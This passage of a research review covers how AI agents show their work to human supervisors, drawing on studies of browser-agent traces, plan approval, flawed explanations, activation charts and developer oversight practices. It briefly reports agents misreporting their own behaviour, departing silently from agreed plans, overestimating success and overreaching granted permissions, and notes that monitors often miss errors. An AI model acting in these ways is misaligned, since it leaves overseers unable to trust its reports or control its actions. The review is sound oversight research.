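This ranking of the designs is suggestive at best. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so the best and worst designs were only six judgements apart. Each design also had its own three tasks, and one set may have been harder than the others. On some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

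The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a page. A flowchart might show that the agent opened the ticket price page without showing that it copied the wrong price. The list of requirements directed attention to the answer itself. One participant liked that the list showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two designs made the agent seem more confident than the evidence justified.

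Participants took longest with the list, and they consulted the original trace eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited summary. Some felt lost without the order of events. Their confusion may have helped by giving them a reason to look at the evidence. On average, participants liked the list best and the original trace least, but ranked the original trace highest for checking an answer, because of its detail.

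Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested Trace2Flow, which turns the record of a completed run into an editable diagram of its operations and their dependencies. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed completed runs that contained errors, some from the agent and some from the original request. They understood the runs better and detected more errors with the diagram than with prompting alone. The diagram mainly added Level 1 information.

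This result is consistent with the flowchart's poor performance, because Wu and colleagues compared having a diagram with not having one, while the Microsoft researchers compared a flowchart with other summaries. Participants in the Trace2Flow study also succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence. Someone who only looks at the diagram and finds the process reasonable may do no better than the people who trusted the flowchart.

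### Faster review and more confidence

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the original trace. Clicking an item highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether the agent had met it.

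Twelve new participants judged recorded runs. Each saw four answers with a version of the existing interface and four with the new one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Both interfaces contained the full trace, so the new one mostly made Level 1 and Level 2 information easier to find. The question marks also showed a form of uncertainty, which the SAT model places at Level 3, but they concerned work the agent had already finished and were not forecasts.

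The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that seconds and confidence ratings can appear on the same scale:

g = J × (M₂ − M₁) ÷ SD

J = 1 − 3 ÷ (4 × df − 1)

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the old and new interfaces, and SD is the typical spread of the scores. J corrects for small samples, which otherwise tend to make differences look larger than they are. For two separate groups of scores, df is the total number of scores minus two. As in the meta-analyses, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

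When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they were faster with the new interface, taking an average of 229.6 seconds compared with 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so the standardized difference is −41.2 ÷ 61.7, or −0.67. There were 26 of these judgements, so the small-sample correction (J) is about 0.97, which gives a Hedges' g of about −0.65.

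| Measure | Old interface | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface, from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48, only because participants accepted all 24 right answers instead of 22. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

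Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the new interface, and confident users are less likely to look again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had drawn up the list from the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface showed a tick as though the claim had been checked. A tick would be better evidence if it came from a log or an independent test.

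### What a study of twelve people can show

The confidence interval for accuracy, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether the new interface affects accuracy. The interval for time also includes zero, so the new interface may save no time.

The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. Confidence was also one of several comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would stand out by chance. The calculation treats the 22 missed errors as independent observations, although some came from the same people.

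An experiment that tests two displays on the same 12 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average difference between each person's two scores is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of those differences. Most display improvements that would be useful are probably smaller than that.

Twelve participants are enough to discover a problem. If one user in five misunderstands a feature, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 participants will misunderstand it (1 − 0.8¹²). The Microsoft studies are therefore good evidence that people accept wrong answers because the process looks reasonable, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

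Participants in the third study could also use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

### Flawed plans that look sound

Users who review an agent's plan before it starts can prevent mistakes, but only if they can recognise a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a live agent based on GPT-3.5. In a simulated environment, the agent carried out six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking flights and repaying a credit card.

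The experiment varied how much control people had. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone could see the plan, which is Level 1 information, and no group received additional reasons or forecasts.

Three of the six plans were flawed. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the software could perform only one action per step, so it carried out only one. The tutorial had explained this rule, but nothing in the plan drew attention to the problem.

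In the two groups that could not edit plans, everyone judged the same six plans. Calibrated trust, as He and colleagues define it, is the share of people who trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. In these groups, it ranged from 81% to 97% on the good plans and from 3% to 21% on the flawed ones. Averaged over the tasks, participants trusted both good and flawed plans 87% of the time, so their sensitivity was about zero. Calibrated trust was high on the good plans only because participants trusted most plans.

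Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, however, because the question was whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome. The fully automatic agent repaid the credit card correctly in 78% of cases despite its flawed plan. In the trip-planning task, the plan was good, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request and succeeded only 6% of the time without help. Trust was most clearly misplaced in the currency task, where at least 80% of people trusted the plan even though it never worked unedited.

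Giving people control did not reliably improve their judgement. Letting them edit the plan raised success on the currency task from zero to 10–13%, but they also damaged good plans. On the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan and the agent then ran it automatically. Checking individual actions helped more on the trip task, raising success from 6% to 23%, because participants could reject the unsuitable itinerary when the agent proposed it.

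People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plan. Most SAT experiments found no rise in workload, but they generally gave people more information to read rather than more tasks to do. The owner of the customer files might find it easy to read the agent's archiving plan but tiring to approve every step.

### What readers miss in an explanation

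In the browser and planning studies, people had to compare an agent's account with a task. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether people notice faults in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 participants read one explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short story. A model had written the explanations in advance, so participants had no live agent or action to supervise.

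The experiment varied the quality of Level 2 information. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. The researchers also varied whether the wording was hedged, neutral or confident.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
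| Sound | 16% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

With the 16% as the false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details, but only 0.75 for missing steps. Readers were nearly as willing to agree with an explanation with a missing step as with a sound one. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common fault in explanations that models wrote without interference. Models given the same test had the same weakness, so adding a second model as a reviewer may not solve the problem.

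Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", reduced the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It made almost no difference to agreement or trust. The 39% estimate combines sound and flawed explanations, so readers may have become more willing to approve of everything rather than less able to spot faults.

Moral judgements are a hard test because readers can't look up the answer, as they could check a timetable when reading about a train ticket. However, the researchers asked everyone directly whether the explanation contained an error, a reminder that users of an ordinary agent don't get.

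A list of assumptions may help users notice steps the agent skipped. For example, aquarium visitors who read "assumes you don't live in Washington" can see that the agent never asked, without having to spot the omission themselves. But the list can also be incomplete. In the third Microsoft study, two participants became suspicious when it contained few or no assumptions. Their suspicion was sensible, since an agent can hardly complete a vague request without making any.

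### Knowing the current step but not the next one

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied a simpler display in a cooking game where 38 people prepared soup with a live computer partner. The partner used a policy trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) rather than a language model. The experiment is still relevant because it tested a small amount of Level 1 information on its own.

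One group read announcements of the partner's current subtask, such as fetching an onion, another group heard them, and a third received none. People who received announcements averaged 114 points, compared with 125 for those who didn't, but they improved faster over the four sessions, by 9.3 points per session compared with 4.6. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a study of this size could reliably detect only large differences.

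Players learned from the announcements what the partner was doing, but little that helped them plan. They wanted to know what the partner would do next and whether it would keep to a role long enough for them to divide the work. They also wanted it to respond to what they were doing. One player complained that the partner kept announcing one thing and doing another.

The announcements were accurate when they appeared, but the partner chose its subtask again at every moment. It had no longer-term plan to display, so any prediction of what it would do next would have been a guess. Language-model agents usually write plans, but the coding agents in SWE-chat abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps.

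The players were asking mainly for a fuller Level 1 display, since an intended next action is Level 1 information. But they wanted it so they could prepare for what was coming, which is why people usually want a forecast. Fernandes and Sardinha describe earlier work in which Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict an agent's next moves in the same game. Displaying those predictions improved coordination.

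Players who heard the announcements also rated their bond with the partner lower, at 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who had none. The researchers suggest that a partner that talks seems to be making commitments, so players feel let down when it changes course. Other explanations are possible, because the spoken group had only ten people and the study didn't control for the effect of the computer voice.

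*ReUseIt* (2025) similarly reported that users' trust in a web agent could collapse when the agent misreported its own behaviour. Participants wanted a brief explanation first, with details on request, and commentary that matched what was happening on the screen.

### A display that bypasses the model's own account

A display can use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, rather than what the model writes about itself. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) estimated how strongly six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, were present in a model's activations, and showed the results as a chart beside the conversation.

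In the study, 246 participants used a live chatbot that held conversations but did not carry out tasks. One group saw no chart, another saw a chart based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message. In SAT terms, the chart shows the chatbot's current state, but people also used it to anticipate the chatbot's behaviour, which is closer to the purpose of Level 3.

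Participants with either chart rated the chatbot's traits more accurately (d = −0.36; negative means less error), and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one. Only participants without a chart came to think they were better at predicting the chatbot. This effect on confidence was the opposite of the one in the third Microsoft study.

The measure of accuracy has a problem, though. The researchers scored people's ratings against the same internal measurements that the chart displayed, so people with a chart had seen part of the answer. One participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, but the study counted this as a large error because the internal score was negative throughout. The participant may have missed something that was visible only in the activations, or the measurement may not have captured the kindness in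 the replies.

Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation rather than read a single value from the screen. That makes the task harder but doesn't provide an independent standard. The experiment shows that ordinary users can learn from internal measurements, but not yet that those measurements would help them catch an agent's mistakes.

### How the results compare with the older experiments

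The older experiments mostly gave one group more information than another. The newer ones made a wider variety of comparisons, so their results are harder to combine.

| Study | Agent | Comparison in SAT terms |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Recorded browser agent | Levels 1 and 2 in a long trace, or the same trace with requirements and assumptions |
| Wu and colleagues | Completed runs | With or without a Level 1 diagram |
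| He and colleagues | Live, with simulated tools | The same Level 1 plan, with more or less control |
| Park and colleagues | Prepared explanations | Sound or flawed Level 2 reasoning |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | Live game partner, not a language model | No information, or the current subtask from Level 1 |
| Karny and colleagues | Live chatbot | With or without a measured state |

Even so, several findings from both literatures agree that reasons help most when the user has something to compare them with. People supervising RoboLeader caught far more wrong suggestions once they could check the agent's reason against the commander's messages. Browser users could similarly check the list of requirements against what they had asked for, whereas a tidy account of the agent's process gives users less to check.

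The third Microsoft study also resembles the pooled Western Australian result, in which people accepted more right advice without rejecting more wrong advice. The resemblance depends on two of 48 judgements, so it may be a coincidence. But there is no sign in either case that a better-organised display is enough to make people catch errors.

Disclosing more information can make supervision worse. RoboLeader's supervisors did worse when the display showed the age of each report along with the agent's reason. In a 2026 experiment with an airline-service agent, the 50 participants detected errors better with partial disclosure than with either an opaque display or full disclosure. Both results favour a middle amount of information, but what counts as "partial" or "full" can differ greatly between displays.

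In the new studies, as in the old ones, people's confidence and trust were poor indicators of accuracy. Browser users felt more confident when they missed errors, and people trusted flawed plans as readily as good ones.

The laboratory displays were accurate even when the advice was wrong, but browser users had to judge an answer using a trace that might itself be false, like the log of the pizza order. Results with agents that write their own explanations may therefore be worse than the older experiments suggest.

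The newer studies also provide little evidence about workload or situation awareness. The Microsoft researchers measured time and recorded complaints about the amount of text, but did not use a workload questionnaire. He and colleagues found an increase in workload, but it came with added control. It is still unclear whether a language-model agent can explain its reasons without adding to its user's workload, as the IMPACT planner apparently could.

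Errors were also unusually common in these studies. Half the answers in the third Microsoft study were wrong, and participants knew their job was to judge them. More capable models have since replaced the ones behind these agents, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. People who use a more reliable agent will encounter fewer errors, but if the automation conundrum holds, they will also check less often and could catch an even smaller share of the errors.

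### The missing test of Level 3

None of these six studies isolates the effect of showing an agent's predictions. The browser runs had already finished, so nothing was left to predict. The planning study showed everyone a plan without an estimate of how likely it was to work. The trait chart helped people anticipate a chatbot's behaviour but did not predict the result of a task.

This gap is unfortunate because accurate statements of uncertainty helped students reject wrong plans in the first IMPACT experiment. But the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated their chances of success, so showing the agents' forecasts might make users less careful.

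An experiment could separate these effects by showing participants the same runs with Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, Levels 1 and 3, or all three. Some participants would see the agent's own forecast, and others would see a forecast corrected using the agent's past record. All participants would have to respond before the agent acted, because a prediction that files will become unrecoverable helps little after the agent has deleted them.

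The effects of individual features also need to be separated in the Level 2 results, because the final Microsoft interface added requirements, assumptions, highlighted screenshots and links at once. Any of these could have saved time, and the ticks could have raised confidence while the assumptions lowered it. A version with assumptions but no ticks would be an obvious comparison.

Such experiments would have to be much larger. Suppose people catch 55% of wrong answers with one display, about the rate in the third Microsoft study, and 65% with a better one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, researchers would need about 370 independent judgements of wrong answers for each display, compared with 24 in the Microsoft study.

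## How much should an agent show, and when?

An operator without time to read everything could ask for detail only when she wants it. The Army researchers whose pilots struggled with a transparent display recommended something like this, with a plain display by default and explanations on request. She would have much less to read, but this helps only if she asks at the right moments.

### Letting the operator choose

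Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the two 2025 experiments in their pooled analysis. The task was the familiar choice between two vehicles, with a Recommender that was right on 80% of missions. Each student completed 50 missions with the plainer display, 50 with the fuller one, and 50 where they chose which to see. The fuller display appeared immediately and added little clutter, so the only extra effort in asking for it was reading it.

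In the first experiment, 73 students studied each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared, rated its difficulty, and then chose a display. A label marked each mission as low or high risk, and mistakes on high-risk missions took more off a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. In the second experiment, 88 students saw the advice immediately and could open the fuller display at any time.

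Students asked for the fuller display on about 41% of missions (39% in the first experiment and 43% in the second), but they differed widely. One in ten asked every time and a fifth never asked, so some users will never see information that a designer puts behind a button.

The missions on which students chose the fuller display had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. Risk made no reliable difference to their choice. They chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones.

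Being able to choose the display did not make students more accurate overall. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of the right advice when they could choose, 92% when they always had the fuller display and 88% when they always had the plainer one. They rejected wrong advice about equally often in all three cases, and their sensitivity did not differ. In the second experiment, having the choice again did not improve their sensitivity or make them reject wrong advice more often. In the first experiment, but not the second, students rated their workload higher when they had to choose.

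Tatasciore and colleagues had expected people to read the fuller display more carefully after asking for it. Perhaps they did, but asked on the wrong missions. Students mostly asked on the harder missions, where two scores carry equal weight, but the Recommender can also miss a hazard on an easy one. In the first experiment, students had to decide whether to ask for the display before they saw the advice, so they couldn't ask in response to a recommendation that looked odd. The fuller display may also have had little to offer, because it did not significantly improve sensitivity in either experiment even when students had it all the time. The researchers could not simply compare missions with and without the display, because the missions with it were mostly harder, so they decline to say that people asked too rarely.

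The result for risk is also less general than it sounds, because losing a few dollars of a bonus is a weak stand-in for losing a vehicle. However, the same kind of bonus did make people check more in the earlier experiment by Loft and colleagues.

People asked for more in a 2020 experiment by Vered and colleagues on a similar task, requesting the fuller information on 68% of trials. They were about as accurate as people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, but they decided faster and reported more trust. Skipping steps would save time however well people chose which to skip, so this is evidence that making people go through all of the agent's reasoning slows them down, but not that they know when they need it.

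### How developers oversee agents at work

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns people a display or checks that they read it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all but one used coding agents several times a week. They described four kinds of oversight.

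| Kind of oversight | What developers do | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | List what the agent must never delete, keep a file of standing instructions | They know little about how the agent works and feel they have little control over it |
| Joint planning | Draft a plan with the agent, split the job into small tasks, write a key piece of code themselves | They can't tell how much detail the agent needs |
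| Live monitoring | Glance at the log or the reasoning, stop an agent that has run for unusually long | The reasoning sounds confident even when it is wrong, and a redirected agent may not recover |
| Later review | Read the changes, run tests, ask another model to check | There is a lot of unfamiliar code, and each fix means reading it again |

The division partly reflects the interview questions, which asked about work before, during and after a run. Still, the developers put their effort into a different stage than participants in most transparency experiments. They seldom watched an agent live, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had already split the work into small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. Developers who hand over a whole day's work at once may need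 more than a glance.

Developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the work later. They treated the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed the rest. They also trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

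These are reasonable ways to save time, but they aren't equally safe. Coding agents often depart from their plans, so a good plan is weak evidence about the finished code. A test result is better evidence if the developer sees the result itself and the test covers what matters.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied a broader group a year later. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the same habits were common. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions and oversight, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee, with three hours left to deliver something, just had the agent generate it, then tested and shipped it.

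| Practice | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69% |
| Check the result at the end | 52% |
| Set limits in advance | 50% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40% |
| Review changes step by step | 31% |

A developer can stop an agent that is obviously going wrong without having watched it closely, which may explain why the 69% seems to conflict with the earlier interviews. Agents also changed in the year between the two studies. Both studies depend on what people say they do. Salerno and colleagues also recruited through contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions.

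In the survey, 70% said they watched more closely when a task was important or risky, and 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But the students in Australia did not ask for more detail when the risk was labelled "high". Developers may be more careful when a mistake could destroy their own work, or they may overestimate how careful they are. A third admitted becoming less careful about permission requests over time.

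When practitioners were asked what they wanted, 58% chose a lasting record or audit log and 56% chose finer control over what agents can access, compared with 48% who chose greater transparency about the agent's activity. Many of them evidently want the information to be recorded without having to read it as it arrives.

### Before and after the task

Most displays explain an agent's actions as it acts, which is often when the operator is busiest. People usually hand work to an agent because they are short of time, and reading about the work uses some of the time they saved. Designers can instead move part of the explanation into a briefing beforehand and a review afterwards, an approach sometimes called displaced transparency. In 2013, Lyons had already described information that a system should present before, during or after an interaction.

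People in human teams often infer what their teammates are doing from a plan they agreed on earlier. Suppose the owner of the customer files and her agent agree on a plan before she leaves for a meeting. The agent will spend 20 minutes listing files, move them in batches of 100, and then test the links from the accounting software. If the archive fills up, it will stop. Half an hour later, without reading anything, she can be fairly sure that the agent is moving files (Level 1), that it is moving them because nobody has edited them for two years (Level 2), and that it will test the links next (Level 3).

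The briefing also shortens later messages, because the agent only needs to report departures from the plan. An owner who knows the plan can understand "archive full, stopped after 700" without having the whole job explained again.

A review after a job can't prevent mistakes in that job, but it can improve the next one. A meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, covering 46 samples and 2,136 people, found that debriefing improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups. Unlike a person, a language-model agent may start its next session with no memory of the review, so someone has to put the lesson where the agent will receive it again. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues called his file of standing instructions "the most important asset" and constantly revised it.

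This approach suits agents that run unattended, because it doesn't depend on anyone watching. It is also close to what the developers already did when they planned jointly and reviewed later. But the case for it is based mostly on human teams, and a language-model agent may depart from the plan without telling anyone. If the agent starts compressing files and deleting the originals, the owner will sit in her meeting with a clear but mistaken idea of what is happening. She would be better off with no idea, since she might then check. A briefing therefore needs software that compares the log with the plan and alerts her to differences, and the agent still needs her approval before it does anything she can't undo.

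### Short waits and finished runs

Many agent jobs take a minute or two, which is tedious to sit through but too short for the user to start anything else. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had caught it looking in the wrong folder. But mostly they found the trace unreadable and felt that watching it wasted their time. When they switched to something else, they kept having to check whether the agent had finished.

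The researchers built Sidecar, a panel beside the main chat in which a second model reads the agent's run. Sidecar lists decisions the agent made without instructions from the user, such as the formula for how many dishes a potluck needs, and suggests directions to explore. Users can also ask it questions without disturbing the agent. Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or simple web programs, once with Sidecar and once without.

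With Sidecar, participants spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. They felt more involved in what the agent was doing (a median of 5 out of 7, up from 3.5), but also found the work more mentally demanding (5, up from 2.5). Six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, and several realised how much their instructions had left out.

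Pu and colleagues did not measure whether the finished work was any better. They also compared the whole panel with no panel, so the list of decisions may have contributed less than the chat or the suggestions. Still, participants' complaints suggest that an unstated decision is worth showing to someone who has an opinion about it. One designer saw a decision about an algorithm, which they had been happy to leave to the agent, but wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. Others felt overloaded when suggestions ran more than one step ahead.

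An agent can show more after a run ends, because the user has more time and the extra detail won't interrupt anything. Wu and colleagues found that people correctly judged whether the agent had done the job in 15 of 23 sessions (65%) with the Trace2Flow diagram and in 7 of 23 (30%) without it.

The diagram helped more with some mistakes than with others. In one task, the request mixed up which articles should go to a messaging channel and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six people noticed with the diagram and one of six without it, since the diagram showed both groups of articles going to the wrong places. In another task, the agent was screening job applicants and accepted a fictional town as a location in Europe. Three of six people noticed with the diagram and two of six without it, because a diagram can show that the agent checked the location but not that it got the answer wrong.

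How people reviewed the run mattered as well. Those who looked only at the output were right in one session out of ten. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request, were right in 17 of 23. More careful people may do more comparing, so this doesn't prove that comparing would help everyone.

A larger problem with the 65% is that every run contained an error, so "the agent failed" was always the right answer. A diagram that made people suspicious of everything would also have scored well. Participants remembered more of the agent's steps with the diagram (94%, up from 78%), which suggests that they understood the runs better, but the study can't show how many good runs they would have rejected.

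### Four designs compared

The table sorts the main options by what the user sees first. No experiment has compared all four.

| Design | SAT levels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everything streamed live | Level 1 and much of Level 2 | Tested in small studies: people miss errors and often stop reading |
| Summary, with detail on request | Mostly Level 1 at first, Level 2 on request | Partly tested: choosing the detail did not improve accuracy, but a diagram with steps to open helped people find errors in finished runs |
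| Assumptions and unmet requirements first | Level 2, with the goal from Level 1 | Tested in small studies: people notice gaps in their instructions, but no clear gain in errors caught |
| Detail scaled to risk and reversibility | Level 3 determines how much of Levels 1 and 2 appears | Untested as a display |

The one advantage of streaming everything is that a user who happens to look can stop the agent. For most people, the stream is more useful as a record. The software can keep the full stream for the audit log that practitioners want and show users something shorter.

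The natural next step is to show a summary and give detail on request, as many agents already do. But a good summary gives the user no reason to look further. The students asked for detail when a job looked hard, and "Moved 1,140 files to the archive" sounds like an easy job that went well. It would help to write the summary from the log instead of the agent's own report, and to open the relevant detail automatically when the log and the report disagree. Nobody appears to have tested whether this catches more errors.

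Putting assumptions first, as the Microsoft requirements-and-assumptions display and Sidecar do, gives the user something she can check against her own knowledge. How much this helps depends on whether the list includes the important assumptions. Sidecar relies on a fast, inexpensive model to find the agent's unstated decisions, and the monitors in AgentMonBench often failed at a similar job. A short list that omits an important assumption may be worse than no list if the user thinks it is complete.

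Scaling the detail to the risk is the most appealing idea in principle. Suppose a fuller display takes t extra minutes to read and raises the chance of catching a mistake by d. If the agent makes a mistake with probability p, and an uncaught mistake costs L minutes, the extra reading is worthwhile when

p × d × L > t

Suppose an agent gets one job in 20 wrong, and a display that takes three minutes to read raises the owner's chance of catching a mistake from 40% to 60%. Reading the display is worthwhile only if a mistake would set her back more than 300 minutes (3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2)). She shouldn't read it before a move she can reverse in four minutes, but she should certainly read it before the agent deletes the only copies of her files. These figures are invented, and most studies have failed to establish how much a display really raises the catch rate.

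Researchers have identified features that designers could use in such a display. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 design considerations, including previews of the next step, indicators of risk, and permission to proceed with high-impact actions. The researchers examined 11 agents that operate a computer's screen, interviewed eight practitioners, and watched 20 people use a mock agent that a researcher secretly controlled. They did not test which combination of features helps people catch mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission request should state whether the user can undo the action and how.

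Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that is the closest thing to a test of a scaled display, and its results are discouraging. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some left the review to a model, and some wrote rules in advance based on an action's consequences. The rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than either alternative. People had set most of the rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and when the agent asked, they approved most of the actions that went too far. The experiment varied who decided and when, while a scaled display would also change how much people saw when they decided. Still, it suggests that marking an action as risky and asking about it is not enough.

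Someone also has to rate the risk of each action. If the agent does it, an agent that has misunderstood the job will misjudge the risk too. Software can instead apply fixed rules, such as showing full detail for any action that deletes, pays or sends something. The agent's misunderstanding is less likely to affect these rules, but they miss actions that are generally harmless but wrong for the job. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others, making only the kinds of edits he had permitted.

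A user can undo a mistake only if she notices it. If the agent shows very little about reversible actions, the owner may not discover the wrongly archived customers until the 30 days are up. Low-risk jobs deserve the least attention while they run, but the agent may need to remind her to check them afterwards, while she can still correct any mistakes.
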